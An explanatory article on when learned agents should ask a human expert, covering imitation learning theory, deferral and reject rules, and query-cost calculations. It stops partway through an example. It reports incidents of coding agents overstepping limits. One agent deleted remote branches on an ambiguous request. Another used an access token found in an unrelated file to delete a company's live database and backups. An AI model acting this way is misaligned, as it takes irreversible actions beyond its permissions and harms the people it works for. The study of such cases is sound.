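# When a learned agent should ask a human: the missing expert at deployment and the cost of a question

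## What it means for a learned agent to ask an expert

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired through training rather than by rules someone wrote by hand. Coding agents are a common kind. A developer types a request in plain English, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until the job looks finished. At any point it can also stop and ask the developer a question.

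Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes a case adapted from its internal incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches exist only on the developer's machine, and others are on a remote server where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local branches, and one short question would have settled it. But a coding agent can run hundreds of commands in a day, and a developer who had to answer a question before each one would save little effort by using the agent.

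### The vocabulary

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Developers adjust the policy during *training*, and the trained agent does its real work during *deployment*.

An *expert* is a person or system that can supply the right action on request. Some papers call this role a "mentor" or "supervisor". An expert needs no special skill. The developer with the old branches counts as one because, unlike the agent, the developer knows which branches the request covered. An *oracle* is an idealised expert who is always available, always right, instant and free.

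A *query* is one request to the expert, whether for an answer, an approval or a takeover. *Deferral* means leaving a decision to the expert. The *query cost* is the total burden of a query, including the expert's time, the interruption and the delay. An agent that should not act alone and cannot get help needs a *fallback*, such as stopping.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In imitation learning, the agent copies an expert. Developers record what the expert did in many situations and train the policy to produce the same action from the same observation. Nobody has to spell out the task's goal, which is useful for tasks like driving a car or writing readable code. But the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. A good driver rarely drifts halfway off the road, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back on, and a policy that drifts a little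 can soon be in a situation the expert never faced.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from scores instead of examples. It tries actions, usually in a simulator or on practice tasks, and receives a numerical score, the *reward*, for the result. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Since nobody needs to know the right action in advance, the agent can become better than any teacher, as chess and Go programs did. But a person must still decide what earns reward, and the agent learns nothing about whatever that person forgot to include. Developers train many current agents with both methods, first training a language model to imitate human text and then applying reinforcement learning.

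Both methods produce a policy that depends on the situations in its training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the agent meets in deployment. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda about agents that ask for help, Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. More varied training data would presumably have helped there.

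A learned agent's training data does not always contain the information it needs. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients, but finds a vase there in deployment. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral. All three possibilities are compatible with the robot's training data, so processing that data better cannot show which is true. Plaut grants that developers could add vases to the training set, but they cannot add every object the robot might meet. New situations also arise after training ends, so the robot needs information from outside its training data.

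The vase example is perhaps a little too neat, because a robot built on a modern language model has learned from a lot of text about vases and would probably leave this one standing. The example of the old branches has the same structure, but general knowledge about version control isn't enough to determine which branches this particular user had in mind.

### Skill, facts and wishes

An agent that does not know what to do next may lack skill, information about the world, or knowledge of what the user wants, and each gap has a different remedy.

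An agent lacks skill when it could not do a step properly even with all the facts. *AgentAsk* (2025), which describes a system for teams of language-model agents that question one another, calls this a "capability gap" and gives the example of mathematics assigned to a planning agent. More explanation seldom helps, and usually somebody else has to do the step.

Sometimes an agent needs only a fact about the world to know what to do, such as whether a test passes or which flights still have seats, and it can often find this out itself. At other times it needs to know what the user wants, which only the user knows. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows agents confusing the two when a passenger asks an airline's agent for a "later" flight. One agent sensibly asked what the passenger preferred, but then asked for a ticket number it could have looked up.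 Another looked up the reservation and the available flights, but never asked what "later" meant and booked the wrong flight.

Li and colleagues analysed 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated customer service and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9% the user. That ratio will not hold everywhere, since customer service relies on a database that other settings, such as a kitchen, lack. Still, it suggests that an agent should not treat asking the user as the default response to every doubt.

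Their method for telling the two apart also makes the distinction exact. The system drafts K different readings of what the user wants. Under each reading k it estimates a set of probabilities p_k for the agent's next action, and it averages these into p̄. Write H for entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. The total uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts:

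H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)] + average of H(p_k)

The part in brackets is large when different readings of the request lead to different actions, and the system then asks the user a question. The last term is large when the action remains unclear even with the reading fixed, and the system then looks for facts. It deals with the user's wishes first, because which facts matter can depend on them. The sum has no term for skill, so the system would treat an agent that doesn't know how to do the job as one that lacks facts, and would send it to look something up.

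Real cases can also fit more than one category. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a robot faces a question about what is inside a closed box. It lacks the fact because it lacks the ability to open the box.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify the reasons why Claude Code paused, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, so about half the pauses concerned the user's wishes. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results. The other common reasons were missing credentials or access (12%) and approval before an action (11%). Lack of skill is not among the common reasons, either because the agent rarely met a task beyond its ability or because it rarely noticed when it did.

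### Four ways for a person to be involved

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Four arrangements are enough to discuss when an agent should ask.

A person can choose each action and have the machine carry it out. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an Arbital essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for this. A person can instead approve each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it, as in Claude Code's Manual mode. Or a person can watch the agent work and override it when something looks wrong, which Christiano calls "human-on-the-loop". Finally, a person can attend to other things and answer only when the agent asks.

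These arrangements differ in who decides when the person's attention is needed. Choosing or approving actions takes the person's time at every action. Watching requires less activity, but the person has to be looking at the right moment and step in quickly enough. When the person only answers questions, the demand on them grows with the number of queries, which can be small. But this arrangement relies entirely on the agent's judgement of when to ask, because nobody else is watching for problems it misses.

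Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a finer distinction, between five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant gives preferences and advice during the work. An approver is contacted only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs approval. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so an agent's capability does not by itself determine how often it should ask. Developers can require a very able agent to consult its user before every step, and they can let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-bounded work.

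Users of one product can move between these arrangements. In Anthropic's usage figures from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these trends as a gradual shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

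### Why "always ask" and "never ask" both fail

An agent that always asks is safe only if someone is thinking about the answers. It also hands the work back to the human, and if a perfect expert could handle every case without effort, there would be no reason to build the agent. Plaut also objects to constant supervision on practical grounds: deployed systems can outnumber the people available to watch them, and even with one person per system, human reactions may be too slow to check each action before it happens.

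Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic was also arguing for its own replacement, an automated check that became the default on most plans in August 2026 in place of human approval of each action. But it is hard to explain why a quarter of sessions had no prompts unless users found them more trouble than they were worth.

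The opposite design, an agent that does not stop to ask, fails less often but more severely. In late April 2026 Jer Crane, who runs the software company PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy kept apart from the live system. The agent ran into a credential that did not match. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), it looked for a fix without asking and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then deleted the company's live database and the backups in nine seconds. PC Gamer reports that the incident ended well because the hosting provider helped.

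Never asking also limits what an agent can do in ordinary work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. One database question asked for a count of "quick" pit stops without defining quick. With every detail restored, four leading models of the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. With the details missing and no way to ask, the success rate was at most 5% on every task in the benchmark. The researchers selected the tasks for that property, so the result is little evidence of how much everyday work is like this. It does show that ability can't make up for a missing detail. Even with a tool for asking questions, the best of the models solved under 40% of the database tasks.

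Newer models still rarely ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for users who leave some requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of the runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%.

A workable agent therefore sits somewhere between the extremes, and duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation of a software package for research on such agents, writes the compromise down as a formula. A weak agent, the "novice", faces a new task with an expert on call, and a second policy, the "coordinator", decides at each step t which of them acts. The score for the step is

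r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α·B·[the expert acts] − β·B·[control changes hands]

Here R(s_t, a_t) is the task's own reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t, and B is a base penalty. Each square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets the penalty for using the expert, and β sets the penalty for switching between the agent and the expert. If both weights are zero and the expert performs better than the agent, the coordinator should always call the expert. If α is high enough, it should never call. Between these extremes, a query is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the penalty for making it.

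Two quantities measure how well an agent uses an expert. The *ask-for-help percentage* is the share of steps or cases in which it queries the expert, and *regret* is how much worse it does than the expert would have done on the same inputs. Either one is easy to reduce to zero if the other does not matter. The remaining questions are why developers cannot simply keep the expert from training available at deployment, and when an agent with a limited number of queries should use them.

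## Why the expert is present in training and absent in use

Suppose the expert from training could stay on after deployment as an oracle. Nobody would then need the agent's own judgement. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An oracle supplies the best action in every situation, at once and at no cost.
2. An agent that queries an oracle at every step therefore always takes the best action, and no learned policy can do better.
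3. So anyone who has an oracle at deployment gains nothing from a learned policy.
4. Developers do gain something from learned policies.
5. So the experts they have at deployment are not oracles. Each is costly, slow, sometimes absent, sometimes wrong, or dependent on information that exists only in training.

This is close to true by definition, since the list in step 5 mostly negates each part of the definition of an oracle. But step 1 requires the *best* action, not just the expert's usual one. A strong chess program would play worse if it asked a human teacher before every move. In this argument, that teacher counts as an expert who is sometimes wrong.

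Researchers' reasons for doing without the expert fit the list. Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, write that people often use imitation because having a human act in real time costs too much. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, point out that a good policy may need too much computation to run while a robot is moving.

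A trained agent need not work alone. The argument rules out relying on an oracle, but not asking a real expert some of the time. A costly expert is worth asking when the answer is worth more than the cost. A slow expert can help with any decision that can wait, and a fallible one can help wherever the agent is more likely to be wrong. If the expert is away, the agent needs a fallback until someone returns. Asking can never help only when the answer depends on information that no longer exists at deployment.

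### How training algorithms remove the expert

Some training algorithms start with the expert in full control and end with a policy that cannot consult the expert. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduces one called SEARN for tasks whose output is a sequence of decisions, such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. People have already labelled the training sentences, so the expert there is a perfect policy that reads off the next correct label. This expert is unavailable in use because new sentences have not been labelled.

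SEARN moves from the answer key to a learned policy in small steps:

1. Start with a policy h that is identical to the expert's policy π.
2. Run h on the training sentences. At each word, try every possible label, let h finish the sentence, and record how much worse the result is than with the best label.
3. Train a classifier h′ to pick the low-cost labels using only what a new sentence will also provide, namely the words and the agent's own earlier labels.
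4. Mix the classifier into the policy. From now on, each decision uses h′ with probability β and the old h otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until h hardly depends on π. Then delete π and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one.

Each round multiplies the expert's weight by 1 − β, so after n rounds the weight is (1 − β)^n. With β = 0.1 and 50 rounds, it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Because the policy draws a fresh random number at every decision, the chance that it calls on the expert at least once in 100 decisions is still about 40%.

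The proof that SEARN works therefore uses a much slower schedule. For a task of T decisions it sets β = 1/T³ and runs 2T³ ln T rounds, which leaves the expert with a weight of

(1 − 1/T³)^(2T³ ln T) ≈ e^(−2 ln T) = 1/T²

Over T decisions, the chance of still needing the expert is then at most T × 1/T² = 1/T. With 100 decisions, that is one in 10,000 per decision and at most 1% for the whole task. The proof treats any such call as a complete failure, because nobody will be there to answer it. The final guarantee is

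loss of learned policy ≤ loss of expert + 2T ln T × (average classifier loss) + (1 + ln T) × c_max / T

where c_max is the expected worst possible loss on an example. Within the last term, c_max/T is the price of deleting the expert. The rest of that term covers the chance that a newly mixed-in classifier acts more than once in the same task. For T = 100 the schedule would take about nine million rounds, so in practice Daumé and colleagues choose the mixing rate by testing on held-out data.

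Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, introduced a simpler relative called SMILe. In each round, a new policy learns to copy the expert's choices in the situations that the current mixture gets into, so nobody has to work out the cost of every alternative. The expert's weight again shrinks as (1 − α)^n, where α is the mixing rate, and Attia and Dayan write the last step as "Remove expert queries". SMILe gives the most weight to its earliest learned policies, even though the first one trained only on situations that the expert got into. With α = 0.1, the first policy gets a weight of 0.1 and the second gets 0.09.

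Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, object that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others, which can make the agent unstable. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), returns a single policy instead. It separates two jobs that an expert can do in training: controlling the agent and labelling what the agent should have done. In round i, the expert controls each step with probability β_i, and the learned policy controls it otherwise. The expert labels every situation that comes up, whoever was in control. DAgger adds each round's labels to a single dataset and trains the next policy on all of it.

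The mixing schedule can be β_i = p^(i−1). With p = 0.5, the expert controls all steps in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. The theory requires only that the average of β_i tends to zero. In practice, giving the expert control only in the first round often works best. The expert keeps labelling until training ends, even after the agent takes control.

SEARN has to remove its expert after training because the expert needs labels, which new sentences don't have. DAgger's expert may be a person who is still available after training, but DAgger learns only from labels that give the right action. The resulting policy therefore cannot ask that person for help unless a developer adds "ask" to the possible actions.

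### Compounding errors

These algorithms go beyond plain copying because it can go badly wrong on long tasks. Ross and Bagnell showed that a copy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε over T steps, if each step's cost is at most 1. At each of the T steps, the copy has about an ε chance of making its first mistake. That mistake can lead to situations the recordings do not cover, where the copy may keep failing for up to T more steps.

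In Matti Kääriäinen's example, which Daumé and colleagues reproduce, each label in a sequence has two possible values and depends on the label before it. A classifier trained with the correct previous label always given may be wrong only 1% of the time. When it has to use its own previous label, an error makes every later label wrong until a second error reverses the effect. Over 1,000 labels, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 475 mistakes instead of ten.

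Interactive training can reduce the growth. If the policy errs at a rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, Ross and colleagues bound the extra cost by uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For ε = 0.1% and T = 1,000, the bound for plain copying is 1,000, which is no guarantee. If the expert can recover from any mistake with at most 3 added to the total cost, the bound for interactive training is 3. But even the expert cannot recover from some mistakes. In that case, u can be as large as T, and interactive training loses its guaranteed advantage.

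For over a decade this was the standard argument for keeping an expert available throughout training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the argument is weaker than it looked. They train the copy with the logarithmic loss, also used to train language models, which adds up log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. They then analyze whole runs instead of single steps.

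Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the copy first differs from the expert, the two behave identically, so the chance of a difference somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. A run that contains a difference loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn. With n recorded runs, Foster and colleagues prove that the copy's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

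8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and the regret grows with T instead of T².

The older bound is still correct. It multiplies the chance that the copy differs from the expert somewhere, which is up to Tε, by a loss of up to T. But when the same network picks the action at every step, as in nearly all current systems, a longer recording also contains more information about how the expert behaves, so the chance of a difference need not grow with T. The same work proves that no method, interactive or not, can improve on this growth without further assumptions. A later theoretical paper, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), calls this result surprising given the earlier results on DAgger.

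The experiments mostly agree with the theory. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, regret did not grow noticeably with the length of the run. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer strings needing a more complex expert. They also construct cases where interaction helps a great deal. In one, a situation the expert never visits would reveal which of two experts the agent is copying, and only an agent that can explore will find it.

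The dispute is about how much of the expert's time training needs. Both guarantees assume that the deployment environment is the same as the training environment. Neither guarantee applies under distribution shift, and nobody is there to correct a policy that cannot ask for help.

### Experts who know what the agent cannot know

Foster and colleagues also assume, mainly for simplicity, that the network can reproduce the expert's behaviour. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that this assumption often fails in practice. A human driver may understand a hand gesture at a junction that the car's own system cannot recognise. A learner that cannot fully reproduce the expert's behaviour will make some mistakes, and it has to act in the environment to find out which are serious.

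Developers often create this mismatch on purpose. In a simulator, they can give the expert *privileged information*, facts that the agent will not have at deployment. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) note in *To Distill or Decide?* that copying such an expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without those facts, but can fail in well-documented ways.

Choudhury and colleagues trained a robot to explore an unknown place with a camera and limited fuel. Their expert, which they call a "clairvoyant oracle", was a planner that had the whole map during training and could compute where the robot should look next. No amount of money could make this expert available at deployment, because it needs the map that the robot is supposed to produce.

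Copying worked well in this case. Choudhury and colleagues show that the trained robot in effect picks a map consistent with its measurements so far and does what the planner would do on that map. This strategy is provably close to the best one when each new measurement adds less the more measurements the robot has already taken, a property called adaptive submodularity.

In other cases, even perfect imitation of the expert can be worse than useless. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues describe an agent facing N doors. Door 1 opens with a fixed code that the agent can learn by trial and error, and it always gives a reward of 1. The others open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. An expert who knows which door gives 2 opens it, but an agent without that knowledge should enter the code for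 door 1.

But the expert never enters the code, so an agent copying the expert never learns to. It sees the expert open each of the other doors equally often, for no visible reason, and learns to pick one of them at random. Its expected reward is

[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1)

With four doors, that is −2/3. More demonstrations would not help, because the copy already matches the expert as closely as possible without knowing where the reward is.

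Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the copy's the *imitation gap*. They prove that, in any situation, the best copy's action probabilities are the average of the expert's over all the situations that look the same to the agent. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the agent starts in the middle. The expert walks straight to the goal. The agent can see only a short way, so at each step it goes left or right with equal probability. If the corridor extends 20 cells each way and the agent can see one cell, it takes 361 steps on average to get within sight of an end, compared with 19 if it walked steadily in either direction.

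Averaging does less harm when a wrong guess rules out a possibility. A more recent proposal, *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), lets the agent search and has the expert label the agent's own history. Say an object is at A, B or C and the agent has already looked at A. The expert never searches because it knows where the object is. It would go to B in some cases and to C in others, so the agent learns to try either. If B is empty too, every label points to C, and the agent learns to look there next. A wrong guess in this example takes one look and rules out one place. In the corridor example, a single step rules out nothing, and in the doors example, a wrong guess carries a penalty of 2.

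The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, is to copy the expert only where copying is possible. Alongside the main policy they train an auxiliary one purely by imitation, using the agent's limited view. At each step they measure the distance d between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's. The main policy then trains on

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), with w = e^(−αd)

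where α is a setting chosen by the developer. If the auxiliary policy reproduces the expert's action, d is near zero and the agent imitates. In the example with four doors, the expert is certain of one door while the auxiliary policy gives each of three a probability of 1/3. The usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then ln 3. With α = 4, w is 1/81, so the agent learns almost entirely from reward.

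In the experiment with the doors, agents using ADVISOR reached the best possible reward of 1. Pure imitation reached −0.59, pure reinforcement learning 0, and other combinations of the two −0.17. In a more realistic test, where an agent had to reach a given point in a simulated building, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time and no alternative did better than 79.0%. When the agent had to find a named object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, succeeding 31.6% of the time against 29.9% for ADVISOR.

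ADVISOR changes how the agent trains, but the agent still works alone afterwards. Asking would help it with the doors only if someone at deployment knew where the reward was. But a passenger could tell the car at the junction the fact it is missing. Whether an agent should ask about something it could not learn from the expert therefore depends on whether anyone it can ask knows the answer.

### An expert used only in training

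*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) applies the same division between training and deployment to language-model agents. The expert is available only in training and leaves behind a short written rule, while the agent's network stays unchanged.

The system runs each training task eight times and looks for points where different runs were in the same state but took different actions. It scores each point by the mutual information between the action A and the final outcome O:

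I(A; O) = H(O) − average of H(O | A)

where H is entropy, as before. If four runs took one action and ended one way while the other four took another action and ended differently, the score is one bit. If all eight ended the same way, it is zero and the choice apparently made no difference. The score doesn't require anyone to know which outcome was right, so it also works on tasks where every run fails.

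The expert receives the highest-scoring points in a single request, then writes a rule of two to four lines and a description of the mistake it prevents. At deployment, the agent first tries the task without the rule. If it fails, the agent's own model checks the attempt for the described mistake. If the model finds that mistake, the agent tries again with the rule.

Liu and colleagues tested four small or mid-sized models on four benchmarks, including database queries and customer service, and accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one round of expert advice and 11.7 in the best of up to ten rounds. The 8.3-point figure is the safer estimate, because picking the best round afterwards favours the method. The procedure also relies on the benchmark's checker to tell whether the first attempt succeeded, and applies the rule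 only if it failed. This prevents the rule from spoiling a successful attempt, but everyday work often has no such checker.

They also tried keeping the expert on call. The agent attempts a task several times and, if most attempts end the same way, returns that result. Otherwise the system may consult the expert about the decision with the highest score, up to a limit on the share of tasks referred. Agents with three attempts and limited access to the expert beat agents with ten retries and no expert in 14 of 16 combinations, by 11.6 points on average. Adding the rule from training raised accuracy by a further 5.1 points on average, so advice given in advance helped even when the expert could also answer on the spot.

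In all these tests, Claude Opus stood in for a human specialist, who might have answered differently. A developer can call on such a model at any hour, but its price keeps it out of routine work. Liu and colleagues put that price at roughly 10 to 30 times the agent's per token.

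## What a question costs and when it is worth asking

Whether a query is worth its cost depends on how likely the agent and the expert are to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent's own choice is wrong in a given case, and q the probability that the expert's answer is wrong. A mistake costs L, whoever makes it, and a query costs c. An agent that acts alone has an expected cost of pL. An agent that asks and follows the answer has an expected cost of c + qL. Asking is cheaper when

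L(p − q) > c, which is the same as p > q + c/L

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even point. It depends only on the ratio of c to L, so a $4 question about a $50 mistake has the same break-even point as a $400 question about a $5,000 mistake. If a question costs more than a mistake, the agent should never ask, since even a mistake it was sure to make would cost less.

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and can refer any of them to a clerk. It has a 30% chance of making a mistake on each of 500 hard invoices and a 0.5% chance on each of the other 9,500. A mistake costs $50, a question costs $4, and the clerk gets 1% of the answers wrong. Asking is worth it when the agent's chance of a mistake is above 0.01 + 4/50 = 0.09, or 9%, so the agent should ask about the hard invoices and handle the rest alone.

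Asking about every invoice costs $40,000 in questions and $5,000 for the clerk's 100 mistakes. That is more than four times the $9,875 that the agent's mistakes would cost if it never asked. Asking only about the hard invoices costs $2,000 in questions, $250 for the clerk's mistakes and $2,375 for the agent's mistakes on the easy ones. The total is $4,625, and the ask-for-help percentage is 5%.

| Policy | Daily cost if a mistake costs $50 | Daily cost if a mistake costs $5,000 |
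|---|---|---|
| Ask about every invoice | $45,000 | $540,000 |
| Never ask | $9,875 | $987,500 |
| Ask only about the hard ones | $4,625 | $264,500 |

If each mistake costs $5,000, never asking becomes the worst policy, and the break-even point falls to 1.08%. It cannot fall below the clerk's error rate of 1%, however much a mistake costs, so higher stakes justify asking only where the clerk is more reliable than the agent. The agent errs on only 0.5% of the easy invoices. Referring those to the clerk would add $38,000 a day in questions and double the mistakes on them, from about 48 a day to 95.

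This assumes that the clerk's answer replaces the agent's. If the clerk instead checked the agent's answer, and someone settled their disagreements, a mistake would get through mainly when both were wrong about the same invoice. At $5,000 a mistake, that check could be worth $4 even on easy invoices.

### Chow's reject rule

The case of a perfect expert (q = 0) has had an exact solution since the 1950s. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read characters printed on checks and other business documents. The machine can either identify a character or reject it, and a person can then inspect the rejected item. Chow's rule is to reject when the most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t, where

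t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If a correct reading costs nothing, t is c/L, and the machine rejects when p > c/L. The same formula works for a fallible expert if the expert's error rate, q, is constant. A reject then costs c + qL, so t is again q + c/L. But treating a fallible expert as perfect can be expensive. If the invoice agent assumed q = 0, it would also refer the easy invoices once a mistake cost more than $800.

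Chow's 1970 follow-up showed how errors fall as rejects increase. At threshold t, each additional reject removes t errors on average. If a question costs c = $4 and a mistake costs L = $50, t is 0.08, so questions at the threshold prevent one mistake per 12.5 asked. Those 12.5 questions cost $50 in total, the same as the mistake. An agent with the best threshold will therefore ask some questions that are unnecessary 92% of the time, and a user who sees only those may reasonably think it asks too much.

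The rule is only as good as the estimate of p, which the agent has to infer from indirect signs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. Most estimates need not be precise, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With a break-even point of 0.09, the invoice agent does not need to know whether its chance of a mistake is 0.2 or 0.4, since both are above that point.

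### When the expert does not know either

An agent that decides whether to ask by looking only at its own confidence assumes the expert is equally likely to be right on every case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a study of systems that pass hard cases from one model to another, confirms that using confidence alone works when the second model is equally reliable on every input, but can fail when that model is a specialist that does well on only some of them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes an alternative in which the agent estimates the expert's chance of being right on each case and compares it with its own.

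A helper can be much less reliable on the tasks where help is needed than on tasks overall. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gave 257 short programming tasks to a small language model and a larger one. The larger model failed 19% of all the tasks, but it failed 44% (43 of 97) of those the smaller model got wrong and only 4% (6 of 160) of the rest. Even a system that knew in advance which tasks the smaller model would fail, and handed exactly those to the larger model, could have solved at most 83.3% of the tasks.

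The same could happen with the invoices. Suppose the clerk gets 25% of the hard ones wrong, because smudged figures are hard for anyone to read. At $50 a mistake, asking costs $4 but prevents an expected loss of only 50 × (0.30 − 0.25) = $2.50. The agent should stop asking, even though it would still get 30% of the hard invoices wrong.

In the extreme case, nobody can know the answer. An agent predicting a coin toss is wrong half the time, and so is any expert, so p − q is zero and asking gains nothing. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. An agent cannot tell from low confidence alone which kind it faces.

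A vague request is different, because the user usually knows what it means. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general form of the break-even rule that covers both situations. Let V be the expected value of the best action given what the agent currently knows. The value of a question is

(average of V after each possible answer, weighted by the answer's probability) − V now

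and the agent asks if this exceeds c. If asking lowers the chance of a mistake from p to q, the formula gives L(p − q). It gives zero for the coin toss, and also for questions whose answers would not change what the agent does. There is no point in asking whether a passenger prefers a window or an aisle seat if only middle seats remain.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong and colleagues add a way for a language model to do the calculation. The model lists what the user might mean, assigns a probability to each possibility, predicts the answers to several questions and picks the question with the highest value after subtracting c. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. When a correct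 diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, the agent kept asking after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

The method did worst when the cost per question was high. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat every alternative at costs of 0.01 to 0.05 per question, but at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would reveal, which does little harm when the cost is low.

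### What the cost includes

The $4 in the invoice example has to cover both the clerk's time and the delay. If the clerk's time costs $60 an hour, a one-minute answer costs $1. If the question interrupts other work and the clerk needs two minutes to get back into it, that adds $2. The last dollar could be for the delay, since the invoice and anything that depends on it must wait.

These amounts depend on when the agent asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites an experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) in which the timing of an interruption affected people's task performance, and a study by Mark and colleagues (2008) that measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed one. A clerk who only answers questions has no other work to interrupt, but the company must pay for a full day. When several agents share one person's limited attention, as in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026),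 a question also takes time that another agent may need.

Lost attention is harder to price. A clerk who has approved two hundred correct invoices may not look closely at the next one. This raises the clerk's error rate, q, rather than the cost per question, c, and it affects every later question, including the important ones. If reviewing all 10,000 invoices raised the clerk's error rate from 1% to 3%, the cost of always asking would rise from $45,000 to $55,000.

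Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, so ten questions cost ten times as much as one. They call this a reasonable first approximation, but later questions could cost less or more than the first. A second question asked right after the first doesn't interrupt the user again, while a tenth may make the user give up on the agent.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, made the user's attention a factor in the system's decisions. His system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then create an appointment, ask whether to create one, or do nothing.

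Each option has a value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. Horvitz puts these on a scale from 0 to 1. The following numbers are only an illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

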